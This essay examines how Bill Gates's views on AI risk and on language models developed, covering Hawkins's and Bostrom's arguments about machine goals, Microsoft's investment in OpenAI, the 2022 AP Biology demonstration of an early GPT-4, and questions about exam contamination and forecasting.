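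In MIT Technology Review's *Bill Gates explains why we should all be optimists* (2019), the magazine's editor also asked him about technology's harmful effects. Gates answered that people live longer, fewer small children die and poorer countries are catching up with richer ones. He admitted that his own luck might colour his view, but thought the picture was good even allowing for that. The trends he cited are good reasons to think that technology has helped people so far, but they don't settle whether a new technology could be dangerous in a new way, as he argued in 2015 that AI could be.

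The annual letters that he and Melinda Gates wrote for their foundation were mainly about subjects such as energy, child deaths and schooling. The 2019 letter listed nine things that had surprised them, from home DNA tests to toilets. AI was not a main subject of the foundation's work, so its absence from the letters is almost no evidence of whether he feared it.

### *A Thousand Brains*, 2021

In November 2021 Gates recommended a book that rejects the fear he had expressed in 2015. Its author, Jeff Hawkins, co-invented the PalmPilot, an early pocket computer, and in 2005 founded Numenta, a company that studies the brain to build better machines. Gates (2021) suggested the book to anyone who wanted to know "what it might take to create a true AI". He had known Hawkins since the 1990s. In a longer review on GatesNotes, he found "tantalizing clues about the future of intelligent machines" in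 the book, according to GeekWire.

Hawkins's theory concerns the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, which people use for perception, language and planning. The neocortex consists of many small columns of cells that look similar. Hawkins thinks the columns all learn in the same way, each building its own models of the world, and that something like a vote among them determines what a person perceives. The title comes from this idea. Fear, hunger and the urge to reproduce come from older parts of the brain.

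In a chapter of *A Thousand Brains* on the existential risks of machine intelligence, Hawkins argues that engineers could copy what the neocortex does without copying the brain's older drives. The result would be something like a map, which can be extremely detailed but has no goals. He also doubts that a machine could suddenly become superintelligent, because even a very fast one would have to learn about the world by interacting with it, which takes time. He thought the technology of the day was nowhere near this point, and Kirkus Reviews (2020) quotes him as writing, "Nothing we call AI today is intelligent."

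Hawkins and Bostrom both think that intelligence does not come with any particular goals. Hawkins finds this reassuring, because a machine will have no desire to survive or take power unless somebody gives it one. Bostrom finds it alarming, because people will want machines that get things done and so must give them goals, which leads to instrumental convergence. Hawkins has a good answer to the idea that machines will become ambitious just by becoming clever, but not to Bostrom's argument. To answer that, he would need to show that engineers can reliably choose safe goals, or that useful machines can do without goals.

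The theory in Hawkins's book supports Gates's assumption at Boao that people learn by a single algorithm. But Hawkins's point about the time needed for learning counts against Gates's claim that a machine running that algorithm would be superhuman almost at once. Gates could have replied that a machine able to read the internet would not have to rediscover everything for itself.

Gates does not discuss any of this in his short recommendation. The omission is more surprising than the one in the foreword to *Hit Refresh*, because the book he was recommending deals directly with a question on which he had taken a public position. But a paragraph in a holiday reading list has little room for an argument, and people often recommend books they partly disagree with. Gates had done much the same in 2016, when he recommended Bostrom's and Domingos's books together.

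Gates's later comments suggest that Hawkins's views had not replaced Bostrom's in his thinking. In March 2023 he named three books that had shaped his views on the risks of AI: *Superintelligence*, *A Thousand Brains* and Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017), which describes a range of possible futures with advanced AI and takes the danger of conflicting goals seriously. He wrote that he did not agree with everything in them and that the authors "don't agree with each other either" (quoted in *[Linkpost] GatesNotes*). He remained interested in Hawkins's approach to building machines. *The Gates Foundation backs an AI wildcard* (Quach, 2024) reported that the foundation had awarded Numenta $2.7 million.

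In a later GatesNotes review of *The Coming Wave*, by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, Gates listed the control problem second, after economic disruption, among the three main risks that he said he often brought up in conversation. The blog post *Bill Gates Reccommends books?* (2025) quotes the passage.

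## What did he expect of OpenAI, and what did the 2022 biology exam show?

Gates followed OpenAI from its first year and for a long time expected little of its language models. In September 2022 one of them got almost everything right on a biology exam at his house, two or three years earlier than he had expected.

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory co-chaired by Elon Musk and the investor Sam Altman. In his March 2023 essay *The Age of AI has Begun*, Gates wrote that he had been meeting the team since 2016 and was impressed by its steady progress. In a 2025 Microsoft Research podcast, he told Peter Lee, the organisation's head, that on his visits he had seen early language models, a small robot arm meant to match human dexterity, and programs that played the video game Dota 2.

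In June 2018 OpenAI announced that a team of five neural networks had begun to beat human amateurs at Dota 2, a game between two teams of five. Gates praised the result on Twitter, and Business Insider's *Bill Gates hails 'huge milestone' for AI* (2018) reported that the teamwork was what impressed him. His praise was a little generous, since OpenAI (2018) said that its programs still played under restrictions. The teamwork also came partly from a setting that the engineers adjusted. One of them explained that each program at first played for itself, and that they changed the weight given to its teammates' success. The programs lost to professionals in August 2018 but beat the world champions in April 2019.

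Some people at Microsoft were less impressed by the games. In 2017 the company declined to supply the computing power for them because of the cost. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research wrote in early 2018 that he suspected OpenAI wanted to show how AI could crush humans, as part of Musk's campaign to make people worry about AI. GeekWire found these exchanges among documents from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft.

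### The billion dollars, 2019

In June 2019 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, sent Satya Nadella and Gates a four-page email headed "thoughts on OpenAI". *A 2019 email from Microsoft's CTO to CEO Satya Nadella* (Confino, 2024) quotes the parts that are public. Scott had been "highly dismissive" of the game-playing programs at OpenAI and Google's laboratories, and now thought this was a mistake. The laboratories had since used the infrastructure they had built to train language models that Microsoft could not easily copy. Microsoft needed about six months to train one of its own models, and Scott thought the company was years behind in the scale of its machine learning. Nadella forwarded the email to the finance chief to explain why he wanted to invest in OpenAI.

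Gates disagreed. Nadella later testified that Gates was clear in "wanting us to just do our own", meaning Microsoft should build its AI in-house. Nadella and Scott went ahead because they thought OpenAI's work on language models was more promising than the alternatives, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in July. In a 2025 interview, quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says Bill Gates told him his big bet*, Nadella recalled Gates objecting more bluntly, "Yeah, you're going to burn this billion dollars". Nadella introduced that line with "I think" and was speaking six years after the event, so his testimony is better evidence of what Gates said.

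The journalist Karen Hao gives a different account in her 2025 book *Empire of AI*. According to Wink's reader's notes on the book, also titled *Empire of AI*, a demonstration of the language model GPT-2 was enough for Gates to approve the investment. Both accounts can be true. Gates was still a director of Microsoft, and he could have been impressed by the demonstration and let the chief executive go ahead, even if he preferred that the company build its own system. But GPT-2 cannot have convinced him about language models in general, because he told Lee that he still doubted them when GPT-3 came out a year later.

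"Burn" was badly wrong as a financial forecast. By October 2025 Microsoft had put about $13 billion into OpenAI and held a stake worth about $135 billion. His preference for building in-house is harder to judge. Google built in-house and ended up with some of the best models in the world, but it started with the machines and staff that Scott said Microsoft lacked.

### Why he doubted language models

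A large language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word. Gates told Lee he had not expected this training to produce anything like the knowledge a person gains from reading a biology book, which the person can use to pass a test and to create new medicines. GPT-3 wrote fluently, but Gates did not think it had that kind of knowledge.

His doubt came from an assumption that somebody would invent an explicit way for machines to store facts, one that people could inspect. A language model instead stores what it has learned across billions of numbers that training adjusts little by little, and nobody designs the arrangement. Gates complained at Stanford in 2019 that deep learning was opaque, and he seems to have taken the opacity as a sign that the method would not go very far. In 2025 he still found it strange that people could not say where in a model a president's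 birthday was stored.

This is odd because Gates had predicted at Boao in 2015 that a machine with a general learning algorithm would learn from the text people had put on the internet. OpenAI trained GPT-3 largely on such text, yet Gates did not recognise it as the kind of machine he had described, perhaps because he was waiting for something that learned more as people do.

Specialists shared Gates's doubts. Sébastien Bubeck, then a researcher at Microsoft, spent a year trying to prove mathematically that models of this type could never reason. In 2022 he brought a problem to a meeting with Gates and Lee that he thought no language model could solve. Gates said OpenAI had just shown him a new model at his house and suggested they try the problem on it, and the model solved it on the spot.

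### The challenge and the dinner

That summer, Gates had asked OpenAI for a model that could pass the AP Biology exam without specific training on the questions. He chose biology because the exam tests critical thinking about the subject as well as memory of facts. American school pupils take the exam, which covers first-year university biology and is graded from 1 to 5. It has 60 multiple-choice questions and six written-answer questions, and each part counts for half the mark.

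Gates's essay and his podcast give different impressions of how he felt about OpenAI's work. In the essay, he was so excited by it that he gave the team a challenge. In August 2023, he told the online educator Sal Khan on *Unconfuse Me with Bill Gates* (Gates, 2023) that he had thought of the model as "kind of an idiot savant" and impractical. He said he had told OpenAI he would pay no attention until it scored a 5 on the biology exam, and had expected that to give him three years to work on HIV and malaria. The podcast fits better with what he told Lee and with his opposition to the investment in 2019.

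Altman and Greg Brockman, another OpenAI founder, brought the model to Gates's house in early September 2022. About thirty people were there. The model got 59 of the 60 multiple-choice questions right and wrote what Gates called outstanding answers to the six open-ended questions. An outside expert marked the exam and gave it a 5. Someone then asked the model what to say to a father with a sick child, and Gates thought its reply was probably better than most people in the room could have given.

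He told Lee that the model got one question completely wrong. Because it had done so well until then, the guests kept thinking the mistake must be theirs. The model had failed at arithmetic or something close to it, as early models were strangely weak at mathematics. The question may have been the one multiple-choice question it missed, or one that a guest made up.

OpenAI also had a commercial reason to impress Gates. According to GeekWire, it had begun negotiating with Microsoft that summer over the investment that became $10 billion in January 2023, and Gates was still advising Nadella. Using an outside grader makes it unlikely that anyone exaggerated the grade, but OpenAI decided what to show Gates and when.

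### Three months or six?

In his 2023 podcast, Gates dated the challenge to June and the demonstration to early September, a little under three months later. His essay also gives "mid-2022" and September. In 2025 he told Lee that it had taken about six months. Business Insider's report on the podcast put the exam in August and the interval at two months, probably because August was when Altman and Brockman asked to come. June to September is most likely, since Gates's two accounts from 2023 are the closest to the event.

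The reports also differ on which model took the exam. Business Insider called it ChatGPT, and The Philadelphia Inquirer described it in 2026 as what would soon become ChatGPT. Gates told Lee it was an early version of GPT-4, which is almost certainly right. ChatGPT ran on the weaker GPT-3.5 when OpenAI released it in November 2022, and GPT-4 became public only in March 2023.

Gates had not mentioned OpenAI's request to Khan, whose organisation, Khan Academy, offers free lessons and practice questions. Khan said OpenAI approached him a couple of weeks before it finished the first training of its new model. It said it wanted the model to be very good at AP Biology, and asked whether it could use Khan Academy's questions "to either evaluate or train". Khan asked what his organisation would get in return, and OpenAI offered possible access to the model. Two weeks later he saw an exam question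 on a screen and guessed C. The model gave the same answer, explained why the others were wrong, and wrote ten new questions.

If OpenAI used the questions only to test the model, Gates's condition was met. If it trained the model on thousands of practice questions for the same exam, the result was less impressive, although students prepare the same way. Khan did not say which OpenAI did.

### What the score showed

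OpenAI repeated the exam, along with many others, and described its method in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It stated that it had done no training specifically for these exams. It also looked for exam questions that were in the training data by accident, marked each exam again without them, and reported the lower score. About 1% of the AP Biology questions were in the training data, and removing them did not change the score. GPT-4 got a 5 whether or not it could see the diagrams, a score about 15% of pupils achieve. GPT-3.5 got a 4.

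*GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, an essay published soon after the model's release, objected that OpenAI might still have tested the model on material it had trained on. A search for matching text can miss reworded questions, and the internet has many near-copies of the same school biology questions. The essay's larger objection was that even without this problem, exams reveal little about a language model because it solves them differently from people. A lawyer who passes the bar exam can usually do much that the exam doesn't test, but a model may not be able to. Bubeck made a similar point when he told Lee that the US medical licensing exam was a great test for humans but a poor one for AI.

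Gates's result also depended on his choice of subject. OpenAI reported scores on fifteen AP exams, and GPT-4 got a 5 on nine of them:

| AP exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental Science | 5 | 5 |
| Biology | 4 | 5 |
| Chemistry | 2 | 4 |
| Calculus BC | 1 | 4 |
| English Literature | 2 | 2 |

If Gates had chosen environmental science instead of biology, a model older than GPT-4 would have passed, while chemistry would have required a newer one. English literature also requires critical thinking, but the results would not have impressed him. The semifinal of the US biology olympiad, a harder biology test, gives a better idea of how much the models had improved. GPT-3.5 scored 43 out of 150, which beat about a third of the contestants, and GPT-4 scored 87, which beat nearly all of them.

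The exam answered part of Gates's question by showing that a model trained on text could learn a lot of biology and apply it to new problems, which he had doubted. But it did not test whether the model could learn from a new book as a person does, and OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 "does not learn from experience". The exam was even further from testing whether a model could create new medicines.

### Fast progress or late news?

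Gates expected OpenAI to take two or three years to meet his biology exam challenge, but it took about three months.

However, OpenAI had already done most of the work when Gates set the exam in June 2022. It finished training GPT-4 that August. Training a model of that size takes months, so the run was very probably under way in June, and the planning had started well before. OpenAI did not build the model to pass Gates's exam, but the exam was a good way to show it to him.

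People inside the company also had reason to expect a large improvement. They had found that a model's error in predicting text falls predictably as the computing power used to train it increases. The relationship is L = aC^b + c, where L is the error, C is the computing power and c is the error that remains however much computing power is used. OpenAI worked out a, b and c from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, it used them to accurately predict the model's final error. It had similar success in predicting how many moderately difficult programming problems the model would solve. Its researchers could therefore estimate how good the next model would be, while Gates was judging by the models he had seen. However, OpenAI did not report a forecast for biology exams, and it warned that some abilities remained hard to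 predict.

The interval therefore reflects what Gates knew more than how fast the field was moving. A better measure of the speed is the little over two years between OpenAI's release of GPT-3 in mid-2020 and the end of GPT-4's training. His guess of two to three years was reasonable for a step of that size, but he made it when the step was nearly complete.

That makes his mistake easier to understand, but also more worrying for anyone who relies on such forecasts. Gates had visited OpenAI for six years, advised its largest investor and seen its work in June. If he could be so wrong about a model that was nearly finished, people with less access could easily be wrong too.

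### The essay of March 2023

Gates published *The Age of AI has Begun* a week after GPT-4's release. He called what he had seen in September the most important advance in technology since the graphical user interface. The programmer Charles Simonyi had shown him that system of windows and icons in 1980, and it set Microsoft's direction for the next fifteen years. Most of the essay is about how AI could help with office work, health and education in poor countries.

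The recent breakthroughs changed his view of the control problem much less. A machine might decide that people were a threat or stop caring about them, he wrote, but this was "no more urgent today" than before the breakthroughs. He wrote that none of them had brought strong AI substantially closer, and that AI still did not control the physical world and could not set its own goals. He repeated his argument from Boao that brains are slow compared with silicon, and thought the learning algorithm that strong AI required "could be a decade away or a century away". He asked whether people should try to prevent strong AI from ever being developed, but did not answer.

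This had a sensible basis, because GPT-4 answered questions and then stopped, keeping no plans from one conversation to the next. A system like that is not about to seize resources. Gates was right that being good at biology exams is different from wanting to take over, which is roughly what Bostrom's orthogonality thesis implies.

But his reasons don't fully support his conclusion. Bostrom argued that a machine can be dangerous even if people choose its goals. In the same essay, Gates looked forward to personal agents that would read people's email and handle their shopping, which means giving machines goals and letting them act. He also wrote that the AI behind ChatGPT could learn to chat better but could not learn other tasks. By then OpenAI had reported GPT-4's results on exams in subjects from law to wine, none of which it had been specially trained for. GPT-4 was still some way from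 strong AI, but it was closer than a program that could only chat.

He also drew no conclusion from how much the result surprised him. He had just been wrong by years about how far language models were from passing an exam, and his estimate of how far they were from strong AI rested on much the same knowledge. His range of ten to a hundred years did allow for a lot of uncertainty, but it would have been more consistent to add that the shorter end now looked more likely than it had in June.

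Gates was more willing to expect rapid progress on ordinary faults. He predicted that in less than two years developers would largely fix problems such as wrong answers in mathematics and made-up hotels. He was about right on mathematics, as by early 2025 the best models could solve competition problems far beyond GPT-4's ability. Bubeck told Lee that spring that models made things up much less, but that the problem was not fully solved.

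In July 2023 he wrote another essay calling the risks of AI manageable, which Fortune (2023) read as dismissing fears that AI could destroy humanity. Two years later he told CNN that AI was improving "at a rate that surprises me" and that several times a day he gave it complex questions to research, according to Fortune (2025).

In August 2026, Gates told The New York Times that technology had truly stunned him three times: when he saw the graphical interface in 1980, when OpenAI came to his house in 2022, and when he looked closely at Claude Code in 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. He said only after the third that loss of control might no longer be a distant problem. This may be because Claude Code writes and runs programs on its own for long stretches, which makes it harder to believe that AI cannot act in the world, whereas the model at his house answered exam questions.
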